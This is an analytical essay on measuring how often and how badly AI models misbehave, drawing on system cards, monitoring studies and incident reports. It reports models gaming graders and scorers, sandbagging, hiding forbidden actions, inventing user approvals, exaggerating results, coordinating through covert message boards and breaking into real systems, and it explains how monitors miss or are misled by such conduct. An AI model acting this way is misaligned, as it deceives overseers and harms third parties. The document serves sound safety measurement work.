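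A test of an AI system may mislead because its prompts differ from what users send, because the model recognises the test, or because the grader is unreliable in the cases that matter. Lynch and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions in cases where it had refused for ethical reasons. When Claude Mythos Preview read that the correct label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, this fell to 16.7%. They had chosen cases on which Claude models tend to show preferences, and stricter instructions cut the 85.6% to 6.7%, partly because the model often declined to give a label. Still, a grader with the same preferences as the model it is checking could report no misbehaviour because of those preferences rather than the model's behaviour.

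Suppose there is a 1% chance that the three billion trials differ from real use in some important way, and that if they do, the true failure rate is one in 100,000. This possibility adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten million, to the estimated failure rate. The expected number of failures in a billion interactions rises from at most one to about 100. As in the earlier example of an uncertain rate, nearly all the expected failures come from the less likely case. Three billion more trials of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same flaw.

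Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty about a tiny reported risk is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because almost any alternative figure is higher. That seems right, but their formula doesn't determine how much higher. It is a good reason to distrust a very small figure, but a much weaker reason to believe any particular larger one. In their example, the one in a million is the product of two guesses. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed report were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be about two in a billion.

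Any argument has some chance of being flawed, but a second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. For AI, a second test with the same prompts and the same grader would add little. A limited release with close monitoring would add more, because it would not depend on anybody's guess about what users will ask.

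Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not. Ignoring the fire risk is sensible for one house, but not for a company whose product adds that risk to a billion houses, which would cause about 1,000 extra fires on average.

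## Rates measured in deployed systems

Once people are using a system, its developer can measure how often it fails from records of real use, without guessing what people will ask. The developer counts the failures found in those records and divides by the number of interactions searched. As in large tests, another AI model usually does the searching, and when the behaviour is rare, that model's mistakes can easily outnumber the real failures.

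### What developers have counted

Some of the system cards, or reports, that Anthropic publishes alongside new models include what its monitors found when its own staff used the models. Anthropic had an automated monitor review completed sessions with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In a few, the model did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. In one case, it came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. The monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and none by the final version of the model.

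Less serious behaviour was more common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent produces many during a task. In one example, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, and supplied a quotation the user had never written.

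These figures are upper limits. A rate of "less than 0.01%" could be one in 11,000 or one in ten million, which over a billion completions would mean about 90,000 workarounds or about 100. Upper limits are also little use for comparing models. Anthropic reported the same limit for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and for Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic thinks Fable 5.1's rate is probably lower than Mythos 5's, but readers can't tell this from the published percentages.

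*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a conversation with Claude could leave someone with false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions that went against their own values. The study used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

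The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told people who believed they were victims of a conspiracy that they were right, using words like "CONFIRMED". These cases are classed as *potential* distortion because a transcript often doesn't show what the user went on to believe or do. Signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

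Sharma and colleagues apply their measured rate to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and get about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorting reality. This is the expected-harm argument with a measured rate in place of Evans's supposition, although it does not estimate how much harm each conversation does. It also assumes that people use this hypothetical chatbot much as they use Claude. About 40% of the conversations in the study were about software development, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A service whose users talk more about relationships could therefore have a much higher rate with the same model.

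### A count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) led to some of the most widely repeated large numbers about chatbots. The internet ethicist Irina Raicu quotes OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder multiplied the first figure by 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 people a week.

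The 560,000 figure describes the condition of users rather than the behaviour of ChatGPT, which may have responded well to most of them. Some people in any group of 800 million would be psychotic or manic even if chatbots did not exist. Estimating misbehaviour requires knowing how often the model responds badly to distressed users, and estimating harm also requires knowing how often a bad response makes things worse.

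OpenAI says that its update reduced responses that fell short of what it wanted by 65% to 80%. Suppose the model used to respond badly to 20% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, and now does so for 5%. That 75% reduction would greatly benefit the people concerned, but the figure of 560,000, which counts the people whose messages show these signs, would not change.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. Vulnerable users may be easier to harm, but this figure describes the users' condition and is not a rate of model misbehaviour.

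| What the researchers counted | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos Preview clearly covers up a forbidden action (Anthropic) | below 1 in 1,000,000 | Claude Code transcript |
| Fable 5.1 works around a restriction (Anthropic) | below 1 in 10,000 | completion |
| Claude could severely distort a user's view of reality (Sharma and colleagues) | about 1 in 1,300 | conversation |
| A user shows possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | about 1 in 1,400 | user per week |

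Each row of the table measures something different, so the rows can't be combined into a single rate of AI misbehaviour. There is also no standard test that would supply one. Schneier and Raghavan point out in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* that dozens of benchmarks measure how well models write code or pass exams, but none measures whether a system does what its user meant.

### False alarms

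Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in one session in a million, and a detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other sessions. Over a billion sessions, the agent would misbehave in about 1,000. The detector would catch about 900 of these, miss about 100, and wrongly flag about a million other sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
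| No misbehaviour | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

Only one flag in about 1,100 is real. Someone who treated every flag as a failure would report a rate of 0.1%, which is a thousand times too high. In general, if the detector catches a share d of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flags that are real is

d × p ÷ [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about nine in ten million.

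The raw count is also nearly useless for spotting changes. If the agent started to misbehave twice as often, the number of flags would rise by less than 0.1%. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't help much, because a 1% relative error in the developer's estimate of the false-alarm rate f changes the result by 10,000 flags, ten times the number of real cases.

Having people read a random sample of the flags works better. In a sample of 10,000, they would expect to find about nine real cases, which suggests about 900 in the full million. The estimate is rough, because nine real cases in the sample are compatible with a total of anywhere from about 400 to 1,700. A second detector can reduce the number of flags people need to read. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 1,800 flags would remain, including 810 real cases. But two copies of the same model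 are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless sessions, so the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. A deliberately broad first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2.3 million for every incident eventually found. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search ended with four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about.

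False alarms matter less when the behaviour is more common. Sharma and colleagues report a rate of 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and the true rate would be about a third of the published one, which is a large error but far smaller than a thousandfold one. Sharma and colleagues also compared the model's ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. This is reassuring about the ratings in general, but a moderate conversation that the model called severe would count as a match, so the figure for severe cases could still be inflated.

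### Missed cases

Reading the flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't reveal the failures that the detector missed. If 900 cases are confirmed, the real total is 1,000 if the detector catches 90% of failures, but 10,000 if it catches only 9%. The developer can't work out the detection rate from the flagged cases, so it has to test the detector on failures found or created in some other way.

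Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because someone who follows Claude's advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Complaints would be an even less reliable measure. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may like being told that they are right, and they are unlikely to report it as a fault.

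A model can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, on three of the four break-ins. It caught two but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the whole thing was a simulation. Three cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but they raise the possibility that monitors tend to miss the worst failures. If they do, dividing the number of failures caught by the average catch rate will give the right total but underestimate the harm.

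Even a search with a perfect detector will miss incidents if it leaves out the records that contain them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was in a set of transcripts left out of the search because the company had not realised they involved internet access.

The figure for cover-ups, below one in a million, is the hardest of the published rates to interpret because the monitor counts only the cover-ups that failed. Anthropic also looked inside the model during some known episodes and found signs of concealment, which could help to catch cases where the text looks innocent. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version, which is good news, particularly as the company had changed the training with such behaviour in mind. But Mythos 5.1, a later model, is among the best that Anthropic has tested at completing a secret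 side task without detection. As models get better at this, a falling count could mean fewer cover-ups or more successful ones.

An unchecked count of flags is likely to be much too high when a behaviour is rare, and a checked count is likely to be too low by an unknown amount. For a billion interactions, the unchecked count could be a million failures and the checked count 900, when the right answer is 1,000 or perhaps 10,000.

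### Per message, per task or per user

In a hypothetical month, a million people each give an AI agent 20 tasks, and each task takes 100 completions. The agent misbehaves in 10,000 of the tasks, each from a different person, and does so in five completions per task.

| Unit | Number per month | Number with misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 2 billion | 50,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Task | 20 million | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
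| User | 1 million | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A company could advertise a rate of one in 40,000 while a critic says that the agent misbehaves towards 1% of its users every month, and both would be right. Any of these rates gives the correct expected number of failures if it is multiplied by exposure measured in the same unit. Multiplying the rate per completion by the number of tasks would predict 500 failures, a twentieth of the true number.

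For agents, the task is usually the best unit for measuring rates of misbehaviour, because deleting a customer's database does the same harm whether it takes the agent one step or five. For harms that build up, such as a chatbot reinforcing somebody's delusion, it makes more sense to count people.

The rate of possible psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users depends heavily on whether it is counted per user or per message. OpenAI's figures for a given week are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The average user sent 26 messages a week in mid-2025, so 800 million users would send about 21 billion. At OpenAI's rates, 2.1 million of those messages would show possible signs, and they would come from 560,000 people, or nearly four messages each. The rate per user is seven times the rate per message, but it would be 26 times the rate per message if each of those messages came from a different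 person. The rate also depends on the period measured. Over a year, the share of users who show signs at least once could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are the same people every week, to 3.6%, if they are different people each week.

A developer can also lower the measured rate by adding interactions in which the failure could hardly have happened. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The wider search found four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The rate fell because the second search included hundreds of millions of transcripts from other kinds of work, not because the models behaved better.

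The published rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 have a related problem, because the monitored traffic mixes staff members' real work with test transcripts. Some of the misbehaviour happened in tests, including one in which Mythos 5 used a self-deleting script to give itself access to files, though it told the user what it had done. The combined rate is too high for ordinary work if such tests provoke more misbehaviour than ordinary work does, and too low if most of them are short and uneventful.

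### Traffic unlike the tests

Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for alignment problems. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when people used it for real work. Anthropic explains that its automated tester, another AI model, has trouble simulating very long sessions.

Real work also goes wrong in ways that test designers don't anticipate. Most of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions came when it lacked access it needed for the task, or when a bug or outage blocked it. A customer with badly configured permissions might hit these obstacles fifty times as often as Anthropic's staff, and would then see about fifty times as many attempts. Anthropic warns that cover-ups may be more common in other kinds of use.

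Models can be very likely to misbehave when they meet certain obstacles. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer that showed a login page, without giving them a password. All of the models tried to obtain login details every time. Like other stress-test rates, this one can't be applied directly to ordinary use.

Some programmers leave coding agents running overnight in a loop that repeats the same instructions until the work passes its tests. The instructions may insist that the agent must not stop or fail, and nobody is there to answer its questions or notice if it starts deleting things. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one in 100,000 supervised tasks and one in 100 unattended tasks. If 1% of tasks are unattended, the average rate is about one in 9,000, and the unattended tasks account for over 90% of the failures. If the unattended share grows to 10%, the average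 rises to about one in 1,000, even though the model is the same.

People are likely to supervise a system less as it becomes more reliable. Anthropic gives this as one reason why Mythos Preview could pose more risk than earlier models even though it misbehaved less in tests. A misbehaviour rate measured under close supervision may not hold once people relax that supervision.

### Is misbehaviour rare at all?

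*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests that misbehaviour is common enough for most users to notice. Its author finds that AI agents often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks that run for a long time without supervision, they quite commonly cheat without saying so clearly. When the author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning it. If then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted straight away that it had not.

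The post offers one experienced user's impressions, mostly of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced. It doesn't count total interactions, so it can't give a rate. The author says the tasks were unusually hard and difficult to check, and expects much less misbehaviour in ordinary programming where a person works closely with the model. The post is therefore decent evidence that mild misbehaviour was common in one demanding kind of work, but weak evidence about what the average user encounters.

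It is also compatible with Anthropic's low rates. The monitors' published figures cover behaviours such as evading restrictions and inventing approvals, and an agent can leave a job half done without doing either. Anthropic reports that people who tried Mythos 5 before its release complained of "laziness", including stopping complex tasks early for no clear reason. A rate can also look reassuringly small because it is measured per completion. If an agent exaggerates its results in one task out of ten, does so only in its final message, and takes 500 completions per task, its rate is 10% per task but only 0.02% per completion.

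AI monitors may miss much of this behaviour. The Redwood author often had a second copy of the model review the first one's work, and found that reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when the instructions did not specify what kind to look for. After reading some write-ups, reviewers wrongly concluded that the agent had achieved something.

If mild misbehaviour is common, a calculation that includes only rare disasters can leave out a lot of harm. Suppose 5% of tasks contain an exaggeration that wastes $2 of somebody's time, and one in a million contains a failure that costs $100,000. Each problem adds ten cents to the expected harm per task, or $100 million over a billion tasks, so the common one deserves as much effort as the rare one.

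Frequent small deceptions and rare large ones may also share a cause. The author suspects that training on work that is hard to grade rewards models for *appearing* to succeed, and worries that stronger versions of this tendency could become catastrophic. If so, frequent small deceptions suggest a risk of rare large ones, though nobody knows the ratio between them. The author gave a 70% chance that the exact problems in the post would be much reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist in work where even human experts disagree about what counts as a good result. Failure rates are also hardest to measure in such work.

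## Incident reports: how severe and how connected the failures are

A failure rate leaves out how much harm each failure does and whether failures happen together. Incident reports describe particular failures, often in detail, so they are a better source for both.

### How bad the reported failures were

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 complaints about misbehaving AI agents, taken from public posts in places such as the software platform GitHub and the forum Hacker News. A language model sorted the posts into fourteen kinds of misbehaviour, and the collection includes only those it classified with at least 90% confidence. A report can have several labels. About 43% of the reports involve overeagerness, such as overriding a user's restrictions to finish a job, and 17% involve destructive actions. Only 6% are labelled as reward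 hacking, which means scoring well on a task without properly doing it.

The reports also have a harm grade. The collection doesn't put a price on the harm, so the costs in this table are invented.

| Grade | Reports | Invented cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (no real damage) | 1,468 (40.7%) | $0 | $0 |
| Minor (recoverable loss) | 1,373 (38.1%) | $20 | about $27,000 |
| Significant (real cost to recover) | 618 (17.1%) | $500 | $309,000 |
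| Severe (irreversible or critical harm) | 121 (3.4%) | $10,000 | $1.21 million |

The other 27 reports have no grade. At these prices, the 3,580 graded failures cost about $1.55 million, or $432 each on average. Pricing every failure as severe would give $35.8 million, which is 23 times too high, while using the median cost of $20 would give about $72,000, which is 22 times too low. The severe cases are 3.4% of the reports but 78% of the cost. The top grade has no upper limit, so a single extreme case could still cost far more than this total.

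These are shares of reports, however, and people are more likely to post about a wiped hard drive than about a small annoyance. Suppose people report one severe failure in ten but only one in 1,000 of the others. The reports would then represent about 3.5 million failures, of which one in 2,900 was severe. The average cost would fall to about $100, and the severe cases would account for about 3% of the harm. So we can't tell from the collection whether most of the harm comes from a few disasters or from many lesser failures. Severe failures could also be underreported relative to lesser ones, because a company that loses its customers' data to an AI agent has good reasons not to post about it. The collection's makers describe the entries as reports, not verified events.

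The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* reports that the worst cases cost thousands of dollars, and attributes the small losses to the small tasks people still give agents. This seems right. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does far more harm if the folder holds a hospital's records than somebody's practice project. Severity estimates from 2025 and 2026 may therefore be too low for later years, even if the models behave the same way.

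METR, which evaluates AI models, grades severity differently. Its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, covers 44 cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

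METR's scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, rather than on the damage. An agent that hides a harmless shortcut can therefore score higher than one that carelessly deletes a database, so the scores can't be used as values of *s* in the expected-harm calculation. They may still be a better guide to future harm than the damage so far, because an agent that can hide a harmless shortcut might be able to hide something worse.

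### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, some of which may have no solution.

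Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they found a way to leave messages on a shared system, and later to get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this message board. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

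The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could make an impossible task look solved. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. None of this could have improved their scores. Most already had the answer the scorer checked for, and the scorer did not test how they had obtained it.

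### Why 700 agents are not 700 independent failures

If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents and 700 joined the attack, the rate was about 2.3%. If the agents had all acted independently, launching another 30,000 would produce between about 650 and 750 attackers 95% of the time.

That prediction would be useless because the agents had so much in common. Most of the activity came from copies of one unreleased model. They used the same infrastructure and made the same false assumptions about the scorer, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The board mattered most, since over 90% of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing quickly joined in. Repeating the test might produce no attackers if there were no message board, or thousands if more agents found it.

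The agents also influenced one another directly. One agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

Even 1,200 agents can give very little information about the underlying rate if they are correlated. If the correlation between any two were 0.5, the formula used for insurers' losses implies that they would be about as informative as two independent agents.

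Still, the incident was more than a single unlucky accident. Agents had set up an earlier message board in May, during training. OpenAI's repairs in early July wiped it, and agents built a new one on 8 July, the day after security tests resumed. The two boards were not independent, because the model behind most of the July attack had trained while the first board was running.

Connections between agents can also make each failure worse. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Suppose 700 agents working separately would each have done $100 of damage, or $70,000 in total, but together they did $7 million. The same number of agents misbehaved, but the average severity is 100 times higher. Dependence can therefore raise the expected harm even though it leaves the expected number of failures unchanged.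 Testing agents one at a time would not measure this added severity.

The unit of counting matters as much for severity as for rates. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the affair as one incident with 12 reports attached. With the invented damage of $7 million, one could count either one incident at $7 million or 700 agents at $10,000 each. Multiplying 700 agents by the damage from the whole incident would overstate the total as $4.9 billion.

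### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found most of the four break-ins described earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, and the company added the fourth in September. The four incidents consisted of seven test runs by four models. Four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise, whose fictional target had the same name as a real website.

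Each agent worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate, but the failures had a common cause. The same outside partner had built all the exercises, and in every case the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. Cutting off that access would have prevented all seven break-ins, even if the models had been no more careful.

The damage varied a lot. In the repeated exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour, so one failure affected many systems the model had not singled out.

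An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack. The damage from the original run may therefore understate the harm such a failure usually causes.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what kind of failure these were. In July it thought they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A count of misaligned behaviour could therefore have left these cases out in July and included them in September.

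Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

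Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

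This tip seems to have done little harm, but a more believable one could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. A severity estimate should include harm that could easily have happened as well as harm that did.

### What happened to the rate afterwards

A company that discovers a serious failure usually acts on it, so a projection that assumes a constant failure rate can be too high. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when its review began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company restarted its internal tests with a system that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed its most advanced training runs. Southern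 (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings.

How much a fix helps depends on how soon somebody notices the problem. Suppose a system causes 1,000 failures a month and a fix would prevent 90% of them. Projecting a constant rate gives 12,000 failures in a year. The total is 2,100 if the developer makes the fix after one month, and 9,300 if the developer makes it after nine.

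Several of these incidents took a long time to discover. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January, and the company did not find it until August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything.

OpenAI had more warning. An internal team noticed agents using the first message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the board again, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI repaired the system after an outage in early July, but the managers handling the response did not realise how significant the message board was. The company detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

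Slow detection during training may even raise the later rate of misbehaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the system had become more common as the run went on. OpenAI thinks training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to probe the system in the July test. If so, every copy of the model shared a tendency that nobody had caught in May.

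Delays also make the recent past look safer than it was. If incidents take three months to surface, the latest quarter will always look free of them. The public knew of none of Anthropic's four break-ins when the company began its review on 23 July, and of all four by 9 September. The count rose because the company had started looking, not because its models were misbehaving more often.

Newer models may behave better. In a simulation Anthropic built to resemble the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Even if the improvement carries over, the number of failures will return to its old level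 once such situations become about 2.7 times as common.

They could easily become that common as people give agents more work and wider permissions. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want* cites the research firm Gartner's forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% a year earlier.

A new model can also be worse than the one before. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. To see how much this matters, it trained a model on 80 environments vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and none of the publicly available models Anthropic tested behaved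 as badly. The next model's failure rate therefore depends partly on quality control that outsiders can't observe. A steady yearly fall in risk would make lasting safety likely, but nothing guarantees that risk will fall that way.

### No denominator and no representative sample

Calculating a rate of reported failures from the 3,607 reports requires knowing how many tasks people gave to agents over the same period. Ten million tasks would mean about one reported failure per 2,800 tasks, while ten billion would mean about one per 2.8 million. The collection is compatible with either rate, and neither includes unreported failures.

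METR's catalogue is even less like a random sample. Eighteen of its 44 incidents come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. A company adds to the public part of the catalogue only if it publishes incidents, so these counts are not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

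Anthropic's July search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs. This rate, like other stress-test rates, does not apply to ordinary use, because the models in those six runs were instructed to break into a computer and lacked the safeguards that protect the released products.

A company could get a more relevant failure rate by picking tasks at random from its own logs and investigating each one. This would work well for common failures, but a sample small enough to investigate by hand would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. People will mostly find the worst failures through complaints or by looking for them, and neither method shows how many similar failures were missed.
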